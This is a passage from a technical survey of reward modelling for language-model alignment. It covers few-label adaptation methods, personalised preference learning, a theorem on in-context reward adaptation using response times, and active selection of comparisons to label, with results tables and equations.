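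A direct preference model could represent all three results, but only if it had data on all three pairs. Without comparisons of B and C, its prediction for that pair would be a guess and could be wrong in the same way. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with approximate models or finite data, the result may still depend on which answers the data cover. Ackermann and colleagues' argument also applies to any preference model that can't reproduce human judgement exactly. And where people's choices do fit the Bradley-Terry formula, a sufficiently flexible reward model trained on unlimited data that covers every answer wouldn't depend on the policy either. The advantage of a direct preference model therefore seems real but narrow, because it removes the errors that come from forcing preferences onto a single scale but not those that come from missing data.

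Munos and colleagues also expect a preference model to be easier to update than a reward model. They think a developer must completely retrain a reward model in each round but can keep a preference model and add to it. D2PO is evidence against the need for complete retraining, because its ordinary reward model stayed accurate with small, regular updates.

Their experiments do not settle the question. They trained policies to summarise online posts and used the language model PaLM 2 to compare the summaries. PaLM 2 chose the best policy trained with a preference model over one trained with ordinary RLHF in about 60% of cases. Munos and colleagues warn that this comparison is not a fair test because the underlying models differed in quality. They also didn't measure how either model's accuracy changed as the policies changed. Their method keeps a KL penalty, partly because a preference model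 may be more accurate near the policy that produced its training data. A more direct test would train both kinds of model on the same set of old comparisons, then measure how quickly each loses accuracy on new, human-labelled pairs from later policies.

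## Teaching a reward model new preferences from few labels

OCRM and MetaRM extract more from old comparisons, but they rely on those comparisons still being correct. When the task changes, or when different people's preferences count, some of the old comparisons become wrong, and reweighting can't identify which ones. The developer then needs new information about what people want. Most methods that need little of this information depend on something the model learned earlier, so the new labels are only part of what they require.

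### GRAM: practising on unlabelled answers

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on unlabelled answers before giving it any human judgements. The reward model is a language model that keeps its ordinary output layer. It receives a prompt and two answers, and outputs the letter A or B for the better one. To score a single answer, it compares that answer with a reference answer in both orders and averages the two probabilities.

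In the first stage of training, the model learns to write both answers to a prompt, one after the other. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_a$ and $y_b$, training raises the probability

$$\pi(y_a, y_b \mid x) = \pi(y_a \mid x)\;\pi(y_b \mid x, y_a).$$

The second factor makes the model predict one answer from the other, which trains it on how two answers to the same prompt can differ. This stage needs no labels, and any language model can generate the pairs.

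The second stage uses human comparisons, but treats each label as only 90% certain, a technique called label smoothing. If answer A won and $d$ is the gap between the model's raw outputs for the letters A and B, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(d) + 0.1\,d.$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as $d$ grows. The second term rises with $d$, so the total loss is lowest at $\sigma(d) = 0.9$, or $d \approx 2.2$. Being more than 90% sure of a label therefore doesn't reduce the loss any further, which limits the damage from wrong labels.

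Wang, Gan and colleagues trained GRAM on about 400,000 general pairs and then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 comparisons for a specific task. With 3,000 comparisons of summaries, GRAM picked the better summary 75.6% of the time, while a reward model trained on all 92,000 available comparisons reached 77.8%. They also consider 1,000 comparisons enough for a good reward model, but they show accuracy at that size only as a curve, both for summaries and for harmlessness, where the full set has 42,000 comparisons.

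The saving is smaller than the figures of 3,000 and 92,000 suggest, because GRAM had already learned from the labels on its general pairs, which probably included some summaries. A second test measured the value of the unlabelled stage more directly by giving each model 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries.

| Unlabelled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
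| 100,000 general pairs without summaries | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs including summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

Training first on unlabelled answers from the new task added 18 points, and training first on unrelated unlabelled answers added 11. The baseline, which skipped this stage, did little better than guessing, so the gains might have been smaller over a stronger baseline. The result is still useful because developers can usually generate many answers to a new task cheaply.

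### FLoRA: adding a preference without losing the task

Fine-tuning a whole reward model on a few comparisons can teach it the new preference but erase what it learned about the original task. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) showed this with a simulated robot arm that had learned to close a drawer. They fine-tuned its reward model on 200 comparisons that favoured approaching from the right. The model then gave high scores only to a narrow range of situations on the right, whether or not they helped to close the drawer. A robot trained on these scores may push the table instead. Marta and colleagues call this loss of the original task catastrophic reward forgetting.

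FLoRA freezes the old reward model and trains a rank-16 LoRA on each hidden layer. These layers are 256 units wide, so a square one has 65,536 weights and its LoRA has 8,192, or 12.5% as many. The paper compares FLoRA with full fine-tuning on six simulated tasks, with two label counts for each. The table gives the returns for three of them, where higher is better. In these three, the new preferences were for the cheetah to hold its head high, the walker to raise its body and the arm to stay off the left side.

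| Task | New comparisons | Old task, FLoRA | Old task, full fine-tuning | New preference, FLoRA | New preference, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 20 | 429 | 210 | −92 | −56 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 450 | 319 | −41 | −45 |
| Walker | 50 | 482 | 328 | 633 | 722 |
| Walker | 100 | 686 | 333 | 917 | 864 |
| Drawer | 200 | 3,576 | 2,971 | −94 | −18 |
| Drawer | 400 | 4,622 | 3,412 | −3.9 | −10.7 |

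FLoRA retained more of the old task than full fine-tuning in all 12 settings. It also satisfied the new preference better in eight of them, but full fine-tuning did better on these three tasks at the smaller label count. With a constrained update, the model seems to learn the new preference more slowly but lose less of the old task. The results vary a lot between runs, so individual rows are weak evidence.

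FLoRA outperformed full fine-tuning in both tests on real robots. In the first, a four-legged robot had to learn from 100 comparisons to stay on one side of the person it was following. It reached its target position in 13 of 20 trials with FLoRA and in 2 of 20 with full fine-tuning. SURF, which adds artificial labels wherever the reward model is confident, succeeded in 15 trials but nearly hit the person in 8, compared with 2 for FLoRA. In the second test, a robot arm had to learn from 200 comparisons to close a drawer slowly. It pushed the drawer in by 2.6 cm with FLoRA and by 0.05 cm with full fine-tuning, but no method closed it completely.

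These label counts leave out the 500 to 20,000 comparisons that trained the original reward models in simulation. A program also supplied the new labels. In the simulated tasks it made errors about 10% of the time, and it judged each recording by the sum of the old reward and the new one, so its labels continued to carry information about the old task. Labels from a person who thinks only about which side the robot walks on would carry less of that information.

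### Gains that shrink on other data

A low-rank update doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work beyond the data it was adapted on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained all their reward models with LoRA at rank 16 and tested them on other datasets without further training. They studied a cheap way to get labels, in which a small language model learns from human or other reference labels on half of a dataset, then labels the other half for a larger model to train on. This set-up, called weak-to-strong generalisation, is also a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

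The experiments used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. Within each group, the datasets differ in their prompts, the style of their answers and how annotators judged them. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was than its 1-billion-parameter Llama teacher after training on HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets.

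| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on the teacher's labels | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| The same with LoRA rank 8 | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| The same, stopped early | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Penalty for moving the weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| SEAM | −15.67 | 9.95 | 6.25 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

In SEAM, an earlier method, the large model writes reasons for and against each answer and the small one picks the label. SEAM did well on the other datasets but lost almost 16 points on HelpSteer3. ANCHOR, Le and colleagues' own method, adds a penalty proportional to the average squared difference between the large model's internal values and those of a frozen copy of the original, measured on the words of the answers. This keeps the model's general representation of text roughly unchanged while it learns the new labels, but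 adds about 14% to training time. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, though one of its models still did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

Le and colleagues conclude that success on the original data can hide failure elsewhere. A Qwen model, for example, beat its teacher by 1.5 points on the harmlessness dataset it trained on but by only 0.5 on another. Their figures support a milder version of this claim, because with plain training the large model still beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 transfers to other datasets, often by more than on the original data.

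The loss is larger relative to a large model trained on reference labels instead of a teacher's. With plain training, the average shortfall was 1.0 point on the original datasets and 6.4 on the others. The teacher's errors account for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points. The other 5.2 remain when the large model trains on reference labels from the original dataset, so more accurate labels from that dataset would not remove them. A modest number of labels from the new dataset would probably help more, although Le and colleagues didn't test this.

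### A new domain without any preference labels

Sometimes a developer has prompts and answers from the new domain but no comparisons. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tests how well preference training carries over in this case. It measures the quality of the resulting policies, not the accuracy of a reward model. Some of its training methods use a reward model (GRPO in the table), and others learn directly from preference data (DPO, KTO and ORPO).

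In the hardest of their three tests, the human comparisons covered summaries of informal Reddit posts, but the policy, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had to summarise news articles. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary. Every method except the first starts by training the policy to imitate example answers, and the columns differ in the examples used. In the last column, artificial preferences for news summaries also replace the Reddit comparisons.

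| Training method | Reddit examples only | Reddit and news examples | News examples | Artificial preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 36.1% | 57.3% | 54.9% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 38.3% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 78.5% |
| KTO | 51.1% | 55.4% | 56.4% | 83.0% |
| ORPO | 35.3% | 57.0% | 57.1% | 82.4% |
| GRPO | 58.8% | 60.7% | 63.1% | 80.2% |

The data mattered more than the method. Adding unlabelled news examples to the Reddit ones in the first stage raised imitation, DPO and ORPO by more than 20 points. KTO and GRPO, which had already transferred better without the news examples, gained less than 5. With the artificial preferences, every method scored around 80%.

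To make them, a larger language model writes a new answer to each prompt, and the procedure marks it as better than the original without anyone judging either. The policy therefore learns what the larger model would write, not what readers of news summaries want. The first row supports this reading, because simply imitating the larger model's summaries scored highest. The judge that scored the summaries was also a language model. Karouzos and colleagues checked it against people only on question answering, where it agreed with them 62–80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

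The artificial preferences also caused mode collapse, in which a policy gives nearly the same answer every time. If a community's preferences differ from those of the larger model, this method would hide the difference and give people less varied answers to choose from.

A new domain can be easier than the original. In another test, the comparisons covered engineering questions and the policy had to answer cooking questions. Even before training, the Llama model did better on cooking (61.4%) than on engineering (54.6%).

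### Steering a reward model with a dozen examples

Other methods leave the model's weights alone. The simplest is to put a few labelled examples in the prompt. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) instead uses the examples to change the model's internal values, or activations. It works on attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one word to another:

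1. The procedure turns each labelled example into a question, such as whether a response meets a given criterion, together with the correct verdict.
2. It runs the examples through the model, records the output of every attention head at the last word and averages these outputs over the examples.
3. A search of 600 steps finds the heads whose averages are most useful for judging answers.
4. When the model judges a new answer, the procedure inserts the stored averages at those heads and reads off the probability that the model's next word is "Yes". This probability is the reward.

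The developer can keep a separate set of averages for each criterion and switch between them without storing another model. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's interface.

The paper tested it on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs that covers chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives overall accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters.

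| Method | Labelled examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model which answer is better | 0 | 72.0% |
| The same with examples in the prompt | 8 | 74.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 130 | 73.6% |
| Activation Reward Model | 12 | 76.1% |
| Activation Reward Model | 20 | 76.7% |
| Activation Reward Model | 40 | 76.0% |
| Activation Reward Model | 80 | 76.9% |
| Activation Reward Model | 130 | 77.2% |

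The first 12 examples produced 4.1 of the 5.3 points gained, and the next 118 added only 1.2. This suggests that the examples mainly help the model make better use of a judgement it could already make. If they were teaching it unfamiliar preferences, accuracy would probably have kept climbing. Accuracy rose by 8 points on reasoning but fell slightly on the hardest chat questions.

The Activation Reward Model helped most against known biases. The paper's own benchmark pairs a correct answer with a wrong one that a language model has made longer, turned into a list or given a more positive tone. Asked directly, Qwen2.5-VL chose the correct answer over a longer wrong one only 1.4% of the time, while random guessing would score 50%. Eight examples in the prompt raised this to only 8.7%, but the Activation Reward Model reached 78.4% with 80 examples of the bias. LLaVA-OneVision improved from 14.5%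 to 49.2%, which is still no better than guessing.

A developer can respond quickly this way after noticing that a policy is exploiting length. But in these pairs the padded answer is always the wrong one, so a model that had only learned to prefer shorter answers would also score well. The benchmark doesn't test whether the steered model still recognises when a longer answer is better.

### One person's preferences from 20 choices

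A person's choices are hard to learn from because the options differ in many ways at once. Someone who picks one film over another may care about the humour, the cast or the period, and the choice doesn't show which. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes each option with 4,096 numbers from a language model. Twenty choices carry at most 20 bits, far too little to determine a weight for each number.

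Their method therefore finds ten dimensions that are likely to matter before the person makes any choices. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into named dimensions, such as privacy and moral integrity for moral dilemmas, or humour and action for films. It also judges which option in a pair ranks higher on each dimension. A regression on these judgements finds the direction in the 4,096 numbers that corresponds to each dimension. The method then fits only ten weights for each new person.

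It can also ask people to correct its conclusions. After each choice, the screen shows three statements such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group of participants could confirm or remove each statement, and another could change it on a five-level scale from strong dislike to strong liking. Nobody wrote free text. If $u_t$ holds the differences between the options in choice $t$ on the ten dimensions, and $y_t$ is $1$ or $-1$ depending on which option the person chose, the method finds the weights $\theta$ that minimise

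$$-\sum_{t=1}^{20}\log\sigma\big(y_t\,u_t^\top\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2 .$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss on the choices. The second keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards $\bar\theta$, the weights that the person's corrections imply, and $\mu$ sets how strongly.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on choices not used for fitting.

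| Comparison | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Confirming or removing statements, added to the named dimensions | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Changing statements on a five-level scale, added to the named dimensions | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of dimensions, which requires no effort from the person. The dimensions may not need names. On films, the ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most predicted choices about as well as the named dimensions did, but the named dimensions did better on dilemmas. Corrections helped most after only a few choices, and less as the person made more.

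People's approval was a poor check on accuracy. Participants who confirmed or removed statements about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, although their corrections had not improved the predictions.

Nobody has tested the method on people's choices between chatbot answers, which is the main gap for reward models. Wojtowicz and colleagues extracted 15 dimensions for such answers, including conciseness and depth, but these captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films.

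### A proof that binary choices are not enough

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, proved a result that seems to rule out much of this. They studied adaptation in context, where a model receives some of a person's comparisons as input and predicts the person's next choice without any change to its weights. They call this "fundamentally impossible" for unfamiliar people if the comparisons record only which option won, even with unlimited examples. The theorem itself is much narrower, because it rests on these assumptions:

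- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and people differ only in the weights $\theta$.
- Choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.
- The features vary between comparisons in the same way for everyone.
- The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the layers in a language model, with most of its parameters fixed.

Let $\phi_j$ be the difference in features between the two options in comparison $j$, and let $z_j$ be $1$ if the person chose the first option and $-1$ otherwise. A model of this kind reduces everything it knows about the person to one average, $m$, and applies the same matrix $U$ for everybody:

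$$m = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j\,\phi_j, \qquad P(\text{first option wins}) = \sigma\big(m^\top U\,\phi\big),$$

where $M$ is the number of example comparisons and $\phi$ describes the new one. The prediction is right for every new comparison only if $U^\top m = \theta$. As $M$ grows, $m$ approaches the average of $\tanh(\phi^\top\theta/2)\,\phi$, and the function $\tanh$ levels off for large values. Multiplying by a fixed matrix can't undo that curve for every possible person.

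Suppose the two answers in every comparison differ by one unit of accuracy. A person who gives accuracy a weight of 1 picks the more accurate answer 73% of the time, so $m$ is $0.73 - 0.27 = 0.46$. A person with a weight of 4 picks it 98% of the time, so $m$ is 0.96. The second person's weight is four times the first's, but their $m$ is only about twice as large. If training has set $U$ so that the model correctly estimates the first person's weight as 1, it estimates the second person's as 2.1 and predicts that they will pick the more accurate answer 89% of the time instead of 98%.

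In this example, the model still predicts the right winner, but with two features it may not. Suppose a person gives accuracy a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 1, and the example comparisons vary one feature at a time. The model estimates the weights as 2.1 and 1. If one answer is one unit more accurate and the other is three units shorter, the person prefers the more accurate one, by 4 to 3, but the model predicts that they will prefer the shorter one, by 3 to 2.1.

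Binary choices can still contain the necessary information. Choosing the accurate answer 98% of the time instead of 73% indicates a stronger preference, and logistic regression, the standard way to fit a Bradley-Terry model, would recover both weights from enough varied comparisons. The model fails because it decodes the average with one fixed matrix. The theorem proves only that, for some populations and some kinds of comparison, the model stays wrong about at least one person.

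### How response times help

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sun and colleagues use a standard model from psychology in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. If the true reward gap is $d$, the averages over many decisions are

$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \tanh(d/2), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{\tanh(d/2)}{2d}, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = 2d,$$

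where $t$ is the response time in the model's units. The curve cancels out. For a gap of 1, the averages are 0.46 and 0.23, and their ratio is 2. For a gap of 4, they are 0.96 and 0.12, and the ratio is 8. The ratio quadruples when the gap does, so a fixed matrix can now decode it. Sun and colleagues proved that the error then shrinks to zero for any new person as the data grow.

Collecting enough data is expensive, however, because the proof averages choices and response times over many annotators who share the same preferences and answer the same question. A single response time is noisy, so the guarantee is weak with only a few annotators per question. Response times are also hard to measure reliably, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. When annotators compare long chatbot answers, their response times would probably depend more on reading speed than on how strongly they prefer one answer.

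In tests, using response times made predictions about unfamiliar people more accurate. The simulated people in the table had weights unlike any in training. The real data came from 42 participants who chose between pairs of foods, and the model received 16 examples from each new group.

| Test | Choices only, familiar people | Choices only, unfamiliar people | With response times, familiar people | With response times, unfamiliar people |
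|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear attention | 93.6% | 78.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | 92.5% | 69.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, GPT-2 | 67.5% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 70.5% |

GPT-2, a small language model, lost more accuracy on unfamiliar simulated people than linear attention did. The theorem can't explain that loss because GPT-2 isn't restricted to a fixed matrix. A more likely cause is that GPT-2 had never trained on people with such weights. If so, a more varied training population might help as much as response times.

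### Why the few-label results don't contradict the proof

The theorem covers exact probabilities for every possible person, while the experiments measure how often a model picks the right winner on average. Even in Sun and colleagues' tests, models that used choices alone stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing. A reward model can be 75% accurate and still be systematically wrong about how strongly people feel, or about a few people with unusual priorities.

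Most of the successful methods also fall outside the theorem's assumptions. GRAM and FLoRA change weights using the new labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues fit a separate logistic regression for each person, which can undo the curve that a fixed matrix cannot. Their five-level scale also distinguishes liking a quality from loving it, so it provides some of the information about preference strength that Sun and colleagues get from response times. ResponseRank also uses response times.

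Activation Reward Models come closest to the case in the proof, since they too reduce the examples to averages and leave the weights unchanged. But the averages pass through the many nonlinear layers of a large language model, which the theorem doesn't cover. The criteria in their tests, such as correctness and safety, had also probably appeared many times in the language model's training data. A group of people with unfamiliar preferences would be a harder test, and the results on RewardBench provide little evidence about how the method would do on it.

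## Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

GRAM still used 3,000 labelled summaries for its new task, and many of those labels probably matched what the model would have predicted. In active learning, a developer tries to use fewer labels by asking people only about pairs whose answers are likely to change the reward model. Picking pairs at random instead takes no extra computation and, with language models, is surprisingly hard to beat.

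### How many bits a label carries

If a reward model predicts that a person will choose the first answer with probability $p$, the unpredictability of the label, its entropy, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At $p = 0.5$ this is 1 bit. At $p = 0.95$, the expected choice carries 0.07 bits and the surprising one 4.32 bits, so the average is $0.95 \times 0.07 + 0.05 \times 4.32 \approx 0.29$. By this measure, one question about an evenly balanced pair is worth about three and a half questions about a pair that the model predicts with 95% confidence.

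But entropy also includes annotator noise. When two answers are equally good, each label has a full bit of entropy because annotators are choosing at random.

Separating the two kinds of doubt takes several plausible reward models. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a measure called information gain. It is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. With two equally plausible models, it works out like this:

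| Model 1 predicts | Model 2 predicts | Entropy of the label | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.00 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.85 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 95% | 95% | 0.29 bits | 0 |

In the top row, the two models assign high probability to opposite answers, so one of them must be badly wrong, and a single label is strong evidence of which. In the row below it, both models give each answer a 50% probability, so the label provides no evidence for one model over the other.

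The usual procedure follows from this:

1. Keep several plausible reward models, for example by training the same network five times from different random starting weights.
2. Search a pool of unlabelled pairs for those with the highest information gain, or simply those on which the models disagree most.
3. Ask a person about them.
4. Update the models with the answers and search again.

This procedure can miss errors after a distribution shift, because models trained on the same pre-shift comparisons can share them. Suppose all five models give an apologetic answer a 95% chance of winning, when only 30% of people would choose it. Because the models agree, the procedure computes an information gain of zero and doesn't ask people about the pair. Asking about random pairs of the current policy's answers would expose the error, since 70% of the labels on such pairs would contradict the models'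 predictions. A developer who is adapting to a shift should therefore probably choose some of the comparisons at random.

### PreferenceEKF

Training five networks takes five times the computation, and five is still a small sample of the plausible models. Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF trains one network and tracks how uncertain its weights are.

Their standard reward model has two hidden layers of 64 units. With 17 inputs, that comes to 5,377 weights, and describing how the errors in all of them vary together would take a table of about 29 million numbers. PreferenceEKF restricts the weights $\theta$ to 200 directions:

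$$\theta = Az + \theta_*,$$

where $z$ is a list of 200 numbers, $A$ is a fixed matrix and $\theta_*$ is a starting point. The table then needs only 40,000 entries. To find the directions, the method trains the network for 420 steps on eight labelled comparisons and saves the weights as it goes. It discards the first 20 snapshots, keeps every second one of the rest, and extracts the directions in which the weights varied most. The last snapshot becomes $\theta_*$.

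From then on, an extended Kalman filter (the EKF in the name) updates $z$ after each label. Engineers use such filters to track, say, an aircraft from noisy radar readings. For a single direction with current estimate $\mu$ and variance $s$, the update is

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + K(y - p), \qquad K = \frac{s\,h}{s\,h^2 + v},$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the predicted probability of that choice, $h$ measures how quickly $p$ changes with $z$, and $v$ is the assumed noise in the labels. Zhou and Biyik start with both $s$ and $v$ at 0.07. Suppose the reward gap grows by 2 for each unit of $z$, so that $h = 2p(1-p)$. If the model predicted 50%, a label moves the estimate by 0.2. If it predicted 95% and the person agrees, the estimate moves by only 0.005, and if the person disagrees, by 0.09 the other way. The filter needs only the latest label,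 whereas the rival methods retrain on all the labels so far. To choose the next question, PreferenceEKF draws 100 reward models from its current estimate and computes the information gain.

Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated tasks, in which robots walked or ran, a robot hand twirled a pen, or an agent crossed a maze. Each question compared two clips of 50 time steps. After the eight warm-up labels, each method was limited to 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A program answered the questions and got roughly 5–15% wrong. The scores below summarise how well each model predicted held-out choices over the whole run.

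| Method | Gain from choosing questions instead of drawing them at random | PreferenceEKF's lead when both choose |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (not significant) | – |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Dropout (one network with random parts switched off) | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.25 |
| Laplace (uncertainty around one trained solution) | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Sampling the last layer only | 0.03 | 0.01 (not significant) |

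PreferenceEKF clearly beat the ensemble and ran about five times as fast. It also did better when it drew only five models. Sampling the last layer predicted choices about as well but took 13 hours instead of 12 minutes.

Choosing the questions, however, hardly helped PreferenceEKF. The figures imply that it scored about 0.04 higher with random questions than the ensemble did with chosen ones, so most of its advantage came from learning more from each label. The small average benefit of choosing questions disappeared when Zhou and Biyik selected them by plain entropy or disagreement instead of information gain.

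With crowd-sourced human labels, no method did better with chosen questions than with random ones, and none predicted the annotators' answers well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators' preferences differed from one another, which a filter built around a single best estimate can't represent. Policies trained on the five methods' reward models performed about equally well, despite the better predictions on simulated labels. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the filter would suit changing conditions, but the preferences in their tests stayed the same.

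### Why the closest pairs are not always the best

A language model's reward model usually computes its score from a list of features, so a label is useful if it helps determine the weights on those features. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, measure this with Fisher information, a standard quantity in statistics. For a single feature, a comparison contributes

$$(\Delta\phi)^2\,p(1-p),$$

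where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference in the feature between the two answers. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest for evenly balanced pairs, but such pairs often have a small $\Delta\phi$. With a weight of 1, a difference of 0.5 contributes 0.06, a difference of 1 contributes 0.20, and a difference of 5 contributes 0.17. The peak is 0.44, at a difference of about 2.4, where the model already predicts the winner with 92% confidence. A comparison between two nearly identical answers has the most unpredictable label and provides almost no information about the weight.

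With many features, the contributions add up to a matrix, and D-optimal selection picks the set of pairs that gives this matrix the largest determinant. If all the pairs differ only in length, the determinant is zero, so this method tends to pick pairs that differ in a variety of ways.

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which pairs of answers to label, using answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each round drew 500 prompts with 45 possible pairs each, and an existing reward model labelled between 125 and 1,000 of the 22,500 pairs. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by D-optimal selection ranked new answers most accurately and most consistently. In a two-dimensional illustration, the entropy rule chose pairs much like random ones. Small rounds with frequent retraining worked better than large ones. Retraining took minutes because the reward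 model was a small network on top of fixed features.

Every rule also did better when it could compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) suggests that this is because such answers tend to differ more in quality, so annotators label them more reliably.

There is a good argument for asking about pairs with similar estimated rewards, though. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) aim to identify the winner of every pair correctly. If the model estimates the reward gap between two answers at 3, give or take 2, the first answer wins anywhere in that range, so another label is unnecessary. If it estimates the gap in another pair at 0.2, give or take 0.5, either answer could win, even though the range is narrower. Their rule therefore subtracts the estimated gap from the margin of error and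 asks about the pair with the highest result (0.3 for the close pair, −1 for the other). In a simplified case with $d$ independent features, one with a small weight $\epsilon$, a rule that only reduces uncertainty needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

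Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) propose nearly the opposite in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Their rule, DeltaUCB, adds the margin of error to the estimated gap, so it selects the pair with the largest plausible difference. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 language models and chose two answers for an AI judge to compare. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the results. The table shows the improvement in percentage points on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, and the average improvement on four other benchmarks when they trained a policy directly on the same pairs.

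| How the pair was chosen | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two answers that might each be the best (DTS) | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| A likely best answer and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 23.0 | 1.6 |
| A likely best and a likely worst answer (DRTS) | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 33.9 | 12.0 |

Asking about the most uncertain comparison brought no clear benefit for the reward model, given that Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 2 points for reward models and 0.8 for policies as noise. DTS and MaxMinLCB did worse than choosing comparisons at random because they are designed to find the best answer. They succeeded, so they kept comparing two strong answers, which produces noisy labels and little contrast.

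The conflict with Zhao and Jun comes partly from different goals. A developer who needs to rank two excellent answers has to ask about close pairs, while one who mainly needs to keep a policy away from bad answers can learn more from pairs that clearly differ in quality. Zhao and Jun's theory also assumes that the reward is exactly a weighted sum of known features.

With active selection, reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full set of roughly 60,000, a modest reduction. But policies did better with 5,000 to 10,000 actively selected pairs than with 60,000 random ones.

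### Where random selection did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit for policies with up to 7 billion parameters, trained directly on comparisons of their own latest answers. Its active method picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest estimated gap. This method had no significant advantage over random pairs in how often a judge preferred the trained policy's answers, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

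The difference from *ActiveUltraFeedback* is more likely to come from the pool of answers than from the selection rule or from training a policy instead of a reward model. Both selection rules favour large gaps, and Melikidze and colleagues' policies also gained a lot. Thirty models of different sizes and families write answers of very different quality, so choosing pairs well can help. One policy's answers to the same prompt are much more alike, and Oh and colleagues suggest that almost any pair of them is a useful training example.

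Selecting examples instead of sampling them at random also helps more when the pool is large and has many easy items. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) trains a model to score each step of a solution, and found that 256,000 examples selected from more than a million worked better than 256,000 random ones.

Repairing a reward model after a policy-induced shift requires labels on the current policy's answers, the kind of pool in which selection helped least. D2PO's results suggest that getting fresh labels at all matters more than choosing which comparisons to label. The tenfold saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* doesn't show which matters more, because it combines the effects of both. Its baseline collected all its labels on the starting model's answers.

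Active selection did prevent some failures in Oh and colleagues' tests. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, some runs with randomly chosen pairs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points, depending on the judge. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

### ResponseRank: using the strength of a preference

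Another way to work with few comparisons is to learn more from each one. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signs of how strongly people preferred the winner, such as a quick decision or agreement among several annotators. These signs are hard to compare across people, since a decision time that is fast for one annotator may be slow for another. ResponseRank therefore sorts comparisons by these signs only within groups where a sign means roughly the same thing, such as all the comparisons by one annotator.

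Let $s_j$ be the score gap between the winner and the loser of comparison $j$, with the strongest preference first. Training raises the probability of the whole ranking of $k$ comparisons:

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{s_i}}.$$

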